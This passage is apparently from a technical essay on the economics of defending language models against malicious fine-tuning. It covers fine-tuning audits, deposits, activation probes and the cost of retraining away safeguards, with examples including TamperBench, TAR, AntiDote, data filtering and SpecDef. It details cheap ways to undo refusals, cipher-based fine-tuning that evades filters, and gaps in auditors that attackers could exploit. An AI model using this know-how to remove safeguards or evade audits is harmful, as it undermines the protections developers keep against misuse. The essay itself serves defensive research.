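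Such checks achieve less when the attacker uses a stolen identity, because the victim of the theft bears much of the penalty. A deposit avoids this problem. The customer pays it in advance, gets it back after a period of normal use, and forfeits it if the developer finds that he trained the model for harm. If the developer audits every job and *d* is 90%, a deposit of about $560 would deter the attacker who gains $5,000, even if he had nothing else to lose. But honest customers would refuse to pay a deposit large enough to deter an attacker who expects to gain millions. A deterred attacker may also turn to another model.

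### How well auditors detect harmful jobs

All these figures depend on *d*, and 90% is optimistic. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured *d* for an AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4. The study used eight harmful fine-tuned models, made with attacks from the research literature, and five harmless ones. All were OpenAI models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and the harmful ones had passed its existing checks.

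The auditor could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a test of 330 harmful requests, and adapt that test to what it found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model for every set of tools, more than 1,400 in all. The table shows the share of harmful jobs caught at three false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
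|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test of the finished model | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, both models, adapted tests and other tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and both models, with ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Giving the auditor more tools did not always help. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an auditor that could read the data and query both models caught 20.3% of harmful jobs, slightly fewer than with the data alone. Adapted tests raised this to 47.7%, and the full set of tools to 56.2%. With no false alarms allowed, however, the full set did worse than the data alone. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% let the best-equipped auditor catch only another 4% of harmful jobs. Combining ten audits nearly eliminated the need to accept false alarms.

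At a detection rate of 56.2%, no audit rate deters the attacker who gains $5,000 and risks $1,000. Even if every job were audited, he would have to risk losing at least $3,900 to be deterred. This estimate is too favourable to the developer, because 56.2% is an average over the eight attacks, and an attacker who knows which one the auditor misses most often will choose it. The false-alarm rates are also rough, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate means a single mistake. The auditor was a 2025 model, though, and newer ones may well do better.

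A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. A developer can therefore have an AI audit every job and randomly select only some for human reviewers, whose time is scarce. One reason to keep some randomness, given by Kim and Choo, is that a fixed filter encourages attackers to design data that falls just below its threshold.

Suppose the AI auditor checks every job and catches 56.2% of the harmful ones, and human reviewers catch 90% of the harmful jobs it missed when they review them. To deter the attacker who risks $1,000, the humans would have to review 69% of the jobs the AI had passed. Without the AI, they would have to review 93% of all jobs, so it helps, but 69% is still a heavy workload. If the attacker risked $5,000, the AI alone would be enough to deter him.

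A developer can also look for misuse after the customer starts using the model. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. They tested it on versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to exchange harmful messages in cipher. The probe detected between 96.8% and 100% of these messages, depending on the cipher. Three of the ciphers were absent from its training. OpenAI's standard content filter detected almost none of the messages. On models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, the probe classified at least 99.6% of messages correctly.

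*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies a similar method to hacking requests in ordinary use. In a replay of attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer.

These rates are much higher than those for auditing jobs, but the probe's task is easier because it is applied to the harmful request itself, while the job auditor has to predict what a customer will ask. Any of these detectors can miss harmful training that differs from the cases used to build the detector, particularly when an attacker knows how it works. Still, a developer that uses both probes and job audits has a second chance to catch the attacker before he gets everything he wants.

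### The cost to honest customers

Nearly all customers of a fine-tuning service are presumably honest, so even an auditor with a low false-alarm rate would flag many more honest customers than attackers. Suppose one job in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 jobs, an auditor that matched Egler and colleagues' best results would catch 56 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, or about 18 for every harmful job caught. A developer could hardly ban all the flagged customers, or keep their deposits, without having a person review each case first.

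Some harmless models are also more likely than others to cause false alarms. In the experiment, the auditor gave high risk scores to a model trained on the role of proteins in disease because it suspected the model of giving false medical information. It sometimes objected to a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, because the model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. That objection had some basis, since fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The developer has reason to block such a model but not to punish the customer.

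Customers of existing services have complained of similar problems. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the company had rejected a dataset as unsafe for its newer models but accepted it for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's own content filter had flagged nothing in the data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported repeating a training run that had previously passed and seeing the model fail. A reply said that OpenAI had released a fix. Two forum posts can't show how common such errors are, but they do show a drawback of being able to change the checks at any time, which is that a business can't be sure a job that passed last month will pass again.

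Deposits also add to honest customers' costs. If the developer kept a $3,900 deposit from everyone its auditor flagged, a false-alarm rate of 1% would cost honest customers an average of $39 per job, about a third of the price of the training. A right of appeal would reduce this loss, but customers would still be without the money and the model until someone heard their appeal.

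## What it costs to retrain a protected model

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot audit the people who retrain it or make them forfeit a deposit. It can deter them only by making retraining expensive or the resulting model less useful, so it needs to estimate the attack cost, *c(s)*. The computing needed to undo most published safeguards costs very little, though data and skill can cost far more.

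### The attack-cost function

The attack cost is a minimum over all possible attacks *a*:

*c(s)* = min over *a* of [compute(*a*) + data(*a*) + skill(*a*)],

where the retrained model must reach a stated level of harmful capability, *h*, and keep a stated level of general ability, *τ*.

The second condition exists because careless retraining can ruin a model. *TamperBench* looked for the retraining settings that made an open model, Qwen3-8B, comply most fully with harmful requests, regardless of the damage to its other abilities. The model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state rarely refuses requests, but it is little help to an attacker.

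The cost of attacking the same model can vary greatly with *h*. If the model already has the knowledge an attacker wants but refuses to share it, a little retraining is enough. In *TamperBench*, 64 training examples brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93 on a scale of harmful compliance from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a full, specific and convincing answer). Teaching a model something it never learned takes much more text, which someone has to find or write.

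Successful attacks provide more information about *c(s)* than failed ones because the cost of a successful attack is an upper limit on *c(s)*, though a cheaper attack may exist. A failed attack rules out only that attack at that budget.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B in which various defences had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. One defence was TAR, a well-known form of tamper-resistant training. At the slowest of five training speeds, the TAR model answered only 31% of test questions correctly after 510 steps, when guessing would get 25%. At the two fastest speeds, it scored above 60% after about 66 steps. A tester who tried only the slowest speed could truthfully have reported that TAR withstood more than 500 steps.

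### From training steps to dollars

Papers on tamper resistance usually measure retraining in tokens (words or parts of words) or steps (updates of the weights, each based on one batch of text). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to convert both into money. Each step of its attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters processed 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 tokens. The attack used 305 million tokens, or about 9,300 steps, and ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors (GPUs).

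17 hours × 2 GPUs = 34 GPU-hours

34 GPU-hours × $3 = $102

The $3 is an assumed hourly rent for one such GPU. Even at $10 an hour, the attack would cost only $340. Training costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so at $3 an hour the same attack on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,000. If each of the 66 steps that undid TAR processed as much text as a step in this attack, all 66 together cost less than a dollar.

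Data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 24,453 documents collected for WMDP, a research benchmark of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are related to weapons or attacks but fairly harmless in themselves. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. The researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training data, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to produce because fewer people have the expertise.

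Suppose an attacker's data cost $50,000 and the computing $100. A safeguard that made the attack run for ten times as many steps would raise the total from $50,100 to $51,000, or by less than 2%, because the attacker could reuse the same documents. If he already had the data, his cost would rise from $100 to $1,000, which most serious attackers could still afford. Extra steps therefore add little protection in either case. A safeguard that forced him to collect ten times as many distinct documents would be much more valuable.

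It is unclear how much data an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues say the link between the effort put into a dataset and the harm it enables is poorly understood. Models can also generate some of the data, as o3 did for OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss.

One month of a specialist's time, at an assumed $15,000, would cost about 150 times as much as the computing in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Software can do some of the specialist's work. For each attack on each model, *TamperBench* used a program to try 40 combinations of settings and keep the most harmful one that left the model useful. If every trial took a full GPU-hour, each search would cost $120. The attacker would still need to know what to ask the model for and whether its answers were right.

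### The game inside the training loop

Tamper-resistant training makes the developer solve a small Stackelberg game every time it updates the model. The developer chooses weights *θ*, a simulated attacker responds with the most damaging change he can make to them, and the developer adjusts the weights with that response in mind. In symbols, the developer solves

min over *θ* of [max over *a* of *Harm*(*a*(*θ*))], subject to *Loss*(*θ*) ≤ *ε*,

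where *a*(*θ*) is the model after the attack, *Loss*(*θ*) measures how much worse the model has become at ordinary tasks, and *ε* is the most the developer will accept. Without this last condition, the developer could "win" by releasing a model that can do nothing at all.

Solving the game exactly would be far too slow, because every update would require a complete attack. If each attack took 34 GPU-hours, 1,000 updates would take 34,000 GPU-hours and cost about $100,000. Training runs often need many more updates.

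Earlier methods therefore simplified the attacker. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing" models, which would be hard to adapt for harmful purposes. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to find weights that resist them. Such methods usually approximate how a change in the starting weights would affect the outcome of the attack, and the approximation can underestimate the attacker. They are also slow and can damage the model. The version of Llama 3 8B released with TAR scored about 18% on *TamperBench*'s test of general ability, compared with 45% for the original.

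Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote* (2026), replaced the simulated fine-tuning run with a second, smaller neural network whose only job is to produce attacks. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The main model processes a harmful request. The attacking network takes the main model's internal activity as its input and produces a small set of changes to the weights, called a patch.
2. With the main model frozen, training adjusts the attacking network so that its patches make a harmful answer more likely than a safe one.
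3. With the attacking network frozen, training adjusts the main model so that it prefers the safe answer even with the patch applied.
4. The patch comes off, and the main model practises ordinary tasks, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers.

The main model minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*(safety under attack) + 0.8 × *L*(ordinary tasks) + 0.3 × *L*(drift from the original).

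Sanyal and colleagues compute only the first of the three losses on the patched model, so that the attack does not distort what the model learns about ordinary tasks. The method is much faster than its predecessors because producing a patch takes less time than a single step of fine-tuning.

AntiDote was tested on ten open models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. After retraining on data that was 20% harmful, the largest model gave unsafe answers to 9.8% of harmful requests with AntiDote, compared with 44.2% with ordinary fine-tuning as its only protection, 33.0% with TAR and 13.5% with Booster, another recent defence. AntiDote had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on nine of the ten models and reduced general ability by less than 0.5%.

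These results are impressive, but they do not show what it would cost to defeat AntiDote, because the experiment held the attack fixed and compared how well different defences survived it. An attacker with his own copy of the weights also doesn't need to make four-fifths of his training data harmless. That mixture is more typical of hosted fine-tuning, where he has to hide the harmful data from an auditor.

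### When the attacker counts his losses

AntiDote's simulated attacker tries to do as much harm as possible and ignores both what he spends and what happens to the model's other abilities. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, describe a more realistic one. He chooses an attack *a* on a model with safeguard *θ* to maximise

*u*(*θ*, *a*) = *A*(*θ*, *a*) − *λ* × [*τ* − *U*(*θ*, *a*)]₊ − *c*(*a*).

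*A* is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers, *U* is its general usefulness, *τ* is the lowest usefulness that satisfies the attacker, and *c*(*a*) is the cost of the attack. The bracket with the plus sign equals the shortfall if *U* is below *τ* and zero otherwise, and *λ* sets how heavily the attacker weighs each point of shortfall. Muhamed and colleagues considered attackers who edit the weights directly, which can be cheaper than fine-tuning, but the formula applies equally well to attackers who retrain the model.

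Suppose an attacker would pay $5,000 for a model that answers every harmful request. His costs have to be on the same scale as *A*, so $250 counts as 0.05. A short attack costs $250, gets the model to answer 60% of requests, and does it no serious damage. A longer one costs $750 and gets it to answer 90%, but leaves the model one point below *τ* on a ten-point scale of quality. If *λ* is 0.3, the two attacks are worth

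0.60 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.55 and 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.45,

so he settles for the short one. If the longer attack did no damage, it would be worth 0.75 and he would choose it.

In this example, the damage to the model deters him more than the extra $500 does. With real computing costs, the difference would be larger, since a $1 attack loses him only 0.0002. This suggests that a developer could achieve more by making retraining ruin the model, as self-destructing models were meant to do, than by making retraining slower. No one has yet made self-destruction work reliably. *TamperBench* counted only attacks that reduced a model's general ability by no more than 10%, and still found effective ones against every model it covered.

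In Muhamed and colleagues' game, the defender minimises the sum of the attacker's success rate, a penalty if the safeguard makes the original model too weak, and the cost of applying the safeguard. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the most harmful one. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium uses the opposite tie-breaking rule, but assuming the most harmful attack is safer for a developer that cannot take back its weights.

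They also propose a test of deterrence that leaves out the attacker's costs. A safeguard passes at level *q* if no attack that keeps usefulness at *τ* or above can get the model to answer a fraction *q* or more of harmful requests. This is stricter than the deterrence threshold, which a developer can also reach by making attacks too expensive.

### Attackers outside the simulation

Simulated attacks are only some of the possible attacks, so the cheapest simulated attack costs at least as much as the cheapest attack overall. A developer that measures resistance only against its own simulated attackers will therefore tend to overestimate *c(s)*. AntiDote's simulated attacker applies one small patch at a time, but a real attacker can change every weight over thousands of steps.

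It is also hard to block every route to the same behaviour, because a large network can behave in much the same way with many different weights. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested defences that keep the retrained weights close to the original ones. It trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far the weights could move. Between step 60 and step 600 the model became much more harmful, though the weights' distance from their original values barely changed.

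*TamperBench* directly tests whether resistance to a weak attacker carries over to a strong one. The researchers tuned two defences against an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Tuning worked well in some cases. Booster, for example, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But when the researchers removed the limits on the attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

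A developer could still use such a defence for hosted fine-tuning. A customer who has to hide harmful examples among harmless ones looks much like the weak attacker in this experiment, and the developer can refuse to run a longer job.

The main *TamperBench* experiment covered 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences built in. It subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident. The most effective attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 while staying within the 10% limit on lost ability. TAR did best among the defended models, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it also caused the large loss of ability described above. *TamperBench* then tested seven defences added to three models and again found none that withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

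These attacks succeeded in tests, so they put an upper limit on the resources needed to retrain each model. That limit is low because none of the models was large and the search for the best attack took only 40 trials. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter in a smaller set of tests.

*TamperBench* did not test AntiDote, but Booster's record is a reason for caution, because it suggests that a defence can do well in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment and still do poorly in *TamperBench*. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiment, Booster cut the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were unsafe from 38.1% to 8.8%. In *TamperBench*, it left the average harmfulness of two similar models within 0.04 of its level without any defence.

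### Removing knowledge instead of guarding it

All these defences are meant to stop a model from using something it has learned. If the developer has instead filtered that material out of the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model rather than just restore the model's ability to use it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one of them on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder filter used a classifier to keep some of the harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training.

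A test-taker who always picks the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so scores can overstate what a model has learned. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format that did not show the options together. In this format the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had no visible effect on their knowledge of other subjects.

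The next attack cost about $100 and retrained the filtered models on hazardous biology text for some 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas defences added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about hazardous biology.

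In the test by O'Brien and colleagues, one well-resourced attempt, with about $100 of computing and a dataset worth far more, did not fully restore the missing knowledge. The test doesn't show how much more would have been enough, and they acknowledge that a different attack might have worked better. Their models were also small, had no training as chatbots, and answered multiple-choice questions instead of helping with real laboratory work.

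Filtering has weaknesses that more filtering would not fix. Adding circuit breaking helped stop filtered models from using dangerous documents that an attacker supplied, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Models whose training data contained no toxic language were not consistently harder to retrain into producing it, perhaps because producing it requires no specialised facts. Training on false documents about biological threats did not improve on filtering and often made the filtered models better at the test.

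In a newer study, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much retraining it takes to undo filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also trained the model for one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker needed to make each model as good at predicting such articles as an unfiltered model of the same size.

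| Model size (parameters) | Filtering whole documents | Filtering individual tokens | Filtering documents, plus reverse steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

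At the largest size, the reverse steps made the attack about 20 times as long. This raises the computing cost from about half a cent to ten cents, based on the price per token of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, adjusted for the smaller model.

The trend is more encouraging than the amounts. The cost of undoing the reverse steps grew more than fivefold as the models grew ninefold, while the cost of undoing document filtering did not grow. If that growth continued, a model with 85 billion parameters would take about 60 million tokens and $250 to retrain, which would still deter almost nobody. Four small models are also a weak basis for this projection.

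Glarou and Jaggi undid filtering with 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues could not with 305 million, most likely because they set different values of *h*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical articles, which is partly a matter of style and vocabulary, and the standard to match was low because it came from a small model that had seen little text. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions, which require facts. In Glarou and Jaggi's own tests, the model trained with reverse steps remained worse at medical questions than the filtered one even after a much longer attack. Neither token count shows how much training it takes to undo a filter unless the attacker's goal is also stated.

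Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that removing individual medical tokens, instead of whole documents, slowed their largest models' progress in medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. This figure describes how much the filter held back learning during the original training, not the effort an attack requires. When Glarou and Jaggi measured the attack on models filtered this way, it took only about twice as many tokens as after ordinary filtering.

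Mild filtering of training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but found that the model performed similarly in biology to o4-mini, which is about as capable in general and had no such reduction.

### What a large budget bought

In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a generous budget and measured how much capability it could buy, rather than fixing a capability and looking for the cheapest way to reach it. The hypothetical attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least $1 million to spend on computing. At $3 an hour, $1 million buys about 10,000 times as much computing as O'Brien and colleagues' attack used. The $1 million is the attacker's assumed budget, not what OpenAI spent.

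After a short additional round of reinforcement learning, the model almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its other abilities. The attack cost for this value of *h* is therefore low, as it is for the models in *TamperBench*.

Increasing the model's skill in biology was harder. The researchers combined public and internal datasets and built extra exercises for the model's weakest area, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The model improved on many tests but remained worse than human experts in that area. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Letting the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve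 its results further.

OpenAI's "High" level means that a model gives novices real help in creating known threats. Since o3 was itself below that level, a skilled team failed to get gpt-oss to it with the methods it tried in 2025. This is another case of a model withstanding a test, but the test was much more demanding than most because the attackers knew the model intimately and had some data that no outsider could get. The researchers note that assembling some of the datasets takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

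The result is probably due more to the model's limited capabilities than to its safeguards. Refusal training added almost nothing to the cost, and halving the biology data made no clear difference. A more capable model with the same protections could cost much less to retrain for the same harmful capability, because the attacker would have less to teach it. A developer therefore cannot reuse an estimate of *c(s)* for the next generation of models.

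### Proved limits

Since no experiment can cover every attack, a developer would ideally have a mathematical proof that no attacker can succeed with less than a certain amount of computation. Rosati and colleagues come closest to providing one. They start from gradient descent, the standard training procedure, in which each step moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error. If the slope of the error changes sharply as the weights move, long steps overshoot, so training has to take many short ones. The number *L* measures this sharpness. Even for the best method of this type, the standard bound on the number of steps grows with the square root of *L*.

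Their defence, SpecDef, raises *L* on purpose. It greatly enlarges certain components of the weights and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same but training it becomes slow. They prove that the enlarged weights set a minimum for *L* under stated conditions. By the square-root rule, the defender has to raise *L* a hundredfold to make training take ten times as long, but this takes almost no computation. Applying the method to ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds.

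SpecDef's protection holds against people who fine-tune the model without knowing what the developer has done to it. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows can restore the original training speed by making the model larger, and that the extra size grows only in proportion to the model's original size. The same weakness affects a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. SpecDef may therefore help prevent accidental damage to a model's safeguards, but it does not set a useful minimum on the resources needed for a deliberate attack.

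No known safeguard comes with such a guarantee against an informed attacker. A developer's best figure for *c(s)* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack found so far. For published weights, that figure can only fall as people discover better attacks and computing gets cheaper.

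## The cheapest route and the division of a safeguard budget

An attacker with several routes to his goal will use the cheapest one that works. The attack cost *c(s)* is therefore the minimum cost over all his routes, and a developer can't raise it by protecting only the more expensive ones. If he can remove a model's refusals by retraining it for $400 or by some other change for $100, a developer that raises the cost of retraining to $4,000 leaves his attack cost at $100.

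### When costs add up

If the attacker has to get past several barriers in turn, the costs of passing them add up. Security specialists model both arrangements with attack trees, which Schneier (1999) presented in *Attack Trees* as a way to model threats. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree. Each branch below it divides either into required steps, whose costs the analyst adds, or into alternatives, of which only the cheapest counts.

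*Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) gives an example in which an attacker has three routes. The first takes two steps, which cost €100 and €200. The second takes a single step that costs €400. A defence blocks the third completely, so its cost is infinite. The attacker takes the first route and pays €300. If the defender raises the cost of either of its steps by €50, the attacker pays €350. Once the two steps cost more than €400 in total, the attacker switches to the second route, and any further spending by the defender on the first is wasted.

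To tell the arrangements apart, suppose the attacker has already got past one barrier. If he still has to get past the other to get what he wants, the costs of the two barriers add. If he doesn't, the barriers guard alternative routes.

By this test, filtered training data and refusal training are two layers of defence against someone who wants dangerous knowledge, because removing a model's refusals doesn't supply the information that was filtered out. Hosted fine-tuning also has layers, since a harmful job must get past the data check, the test of the finished model and the monitoring of requests. But defences against retraining and against direct editing of the weights guard alternative routes.

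An attacker's costs for overcoming several barriers add in full only if each barrier takes separate work. Retraining a model on dangerous documents may both teach it the missing knowledge and weaken its refusals. Overcoming both barriers would then cost little more than overcoming the harder one alone.

If the barriers are layered, an extra $100 of attack cost counts the same wherever the developer adds it, so it should strengthen whichever barrier is cheapest to improve. If they are alternative routes, the developer has to strengthen the weakest one, however expensive that is. If it can't, spending on the others achieves nothing.

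### Dividing a budget among three routes

Suppose an attacker can reach the same result by routes A, B and C, which cost $100, $400 and $1,000. Every route is certain to work, and each unit of defence makes one route $100 more expensive. The table shows the best way to divide the budget.

| Units spent | Route A | Route B | Route C | Attack cost | Gain from the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
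| 0 | $100 | $400 | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | $400 | $400 | $1,000 | $400 | $50 |
| 9 | $700 | $700 | $1,000 | $700 | $50 |
| 15 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $33 |

The first three units all go to route A. After that, the costs of A and B have to rise together, so each unit adds only $50 to the attack cost. Once all three routes cost the same, each unit adds $33. If the developer divided the fifteen units evenly, the routes would cost $600, $900 and $1,500, and the attacker would pay $600. If the developer spent all fifteen on B and C, the attacker would still pay $100 by using route A.

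Azaiez and Bier (2004) prove in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* that this rule maximises the cost of the cheapest attack when a unit of spending raises the cost of a route by the same amount whichever route it is spent on. They warn that a high attack cost is only a proxy for deterrence, since the rule can raise the cost far beyond what any attacker could pay. They also doubt that the model suits attacks that cost almost nothing, such as some attacks on computers, where a defence may do more to reduce the chance of success than to raise the cost. Much malicious fine-tuning also costs almost nothing, at least in computing.

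Their theorem also covers attacks that can fail. Suppose each route has an even chance of working on a particular model, and the attacker tries each one once, cheapest first, until one succeeds. He expects to spend

$100 + 0.5 × $400 + 0.25 × $1,000 = $550.

A unit spent on route A still adds the most, $100, but a unit on B now adds $50 and a unit on C adds $25. Returns also fall more slowly, to $75 when A and B are level and $58 when all three are. A developer that is unsure which attacks will work therefore has some reason to spread its budget. With published weights, the benefit of spreading fades quickly, because once one attacker finds a working route, later attackers can use it.

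For layered barriers that can stop an attacker, Azaiez and Bier reach a less intuitive conclusion. Suppose an attacker has to pass two checks, each of which costs $100 to attempt, and has a 90% chance of passing one and a 20% chance of passing the other. He does best to try the harder check first, so that he usually finds out early that he has failed. He then expects to spend $120. Making the harder check $100 more expensive adds $100 to this, while doing the same for the easier one adds only $20. The defender should therefore start with its strongest barrier. However, the attacker's chance of passing both checks is 18% either way, so the extra cost prevents harm only if it persuades him not to try. (Later research found an error in Azaiez and Bier's treatment of systems that combine the two arrangements, but these simple cases don't depend on it.)

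Routes often share a step, and defending that step raises the cost of every route that uses it. If A, B and C all began with the same step, spending nine units there would raise the attack cost to $1,000, whereas defending the routes separately takes fifteen. Fulkerson and Harding (1977) solved the general problem in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*. Given a network of steps and a price for lengthening each one, their method makes the shortest path as long as the budget allows.

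Filtering the training data can add the same step to every attack route, because attackers have to supply the missing knowledge whichever way they remove the model's refusals. This is a reason to prefer filtering to another defence against retraining when the harm depends on specialised facts.

### Attacks that need no training

Research on tamper resistance has concentrated on how much retraining a safeguard can survive, which measures the resources needed for one kind of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, argues that this test is incomplete because people who run a model themselves can often change its behaviour with fewer resources by methods that don't involve training.

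The study tested three open models: Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, which had safety built into its original training; and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard. The researchers tampered with them in two ways, by manipulating the text the model works from and by suppressing refusals in its internal activity. Safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle, and the share of harmful responses rose substantially.

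A second ICML study, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, reached the same conclusion about defences built to persist after fine-tuning. Its two attacks used very little computing and raised the success rate on three sets of harmful requests from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

In the three-route example, a developer that tested only retraining might spend six units of its budget raising the cost of route B from $400 to $1,000. It could truthfully report that retraining had become two and a half times as expensive, but attackers would still pay only $100 for route A. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test a model's prompts, internal activity and weights before release, and provide safeguards at each level. Under the minimum-cost rule, the developer should also judge the result by the cheapest successful attack at any level rather than by an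 average.

Resistance to fine-tuning still has some value. If an attack without training succeeds on only 16% of requests, an attacker who wants a reliable model may have to fine-tune it. In *TamperBench*, which also covers attacks that alter a model's internal activity, a form of fine-tuning was typically the most severe attack. The cheapest route also depends on *h*, the level of harmful capability the attacker wants, because suppressing refusals can't teach the model a new skill.

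### When the attacker makes a new plan

A developer rarely has a complete list of routes and their costs. In Letchford and Vorobeychik's *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (2013), the attacker instead builds a route from individual actions. Each action has a cost, requires certain conditions and creates new ones. For example, an attacker may need an identity card to enter a building, and may need to be inside to use a computer there. He chooses the route whose value to him most exceeds its cost. The defender moves first, paying to remove some of the actions, and the attacker then builds the best route he can from the rest.

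The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of actions, so the defender can't compare them all. Letchford and Vorobeychik's method builds up a list of the plans that matter:

1. Find the best set of actions to block, given the attack plans found so far.
2. Work out the attacker's best plan when those actions are unavailable.
3. If he prefers it to every plan on the list, add it and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

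A developer does something similar when it asks a red team (people hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it) to break a model, fixes what they find and asks them to try again. The formal method is certain to reach the best defence because it starts from a complete list of actions and can find the attacker's best plan. A red team has no such list, so it may miss an attack.

Letchford and Vorobeychik also tested a simpler rule, in which the defender repeatedly looks at the attacker's current plan and makes the block that helps the defender most. On problems with 46 to 490 possible actions, the rule did nearly as well as the exact method, and on the larger problems it used about a tenth of the memory. But it can fail badly when two routes lead to the same harm. Suppose the harm is $10 million and each route costs $1 million to block. Blocking one prevents nothing, because the attacker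 takes the other, so a defender following the rule stops without spending anything. Blocking both would cost $2 million and prevent the $10 million harm.

The model also handles attackers who can retry a failed action. If an action costs $100 and works one time in four, the attacker expects to pay $400 for a success, so the defender can treat it as an action that always works and costs $400. Allowing retries fits attacks on published weights better than Azaiez and Bier's assumption that the attacker tries each route once, provided that the failures are due to chance and not to the route being unworkable.

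In computer networks, a defender can often remove a step from an attack by repairing a flaw. In *Plan Interdiction Games*, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2018) found that repairing relatively few well-chosen flaws significantly reduced a network's risk. Safeguards inside published weights seldom remove a step, so the three-route calculation, in which defence only raises the price of each route, usually fits them better. A hosted service can remove steps, because its customers never hold the weights and so can't edit them.

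### When waiting is rational

A defender who doesn't know which route is cheapest could leave some routes open and see which one attackers use. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) shows when this makes sense. In its model, a defender faces 25 threats and can buy a separate defence against each. The defender knows the cost of each defence but has only estimates of what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, uses the cheapest open route if it is profitable. The defender can then close that route before the next round.

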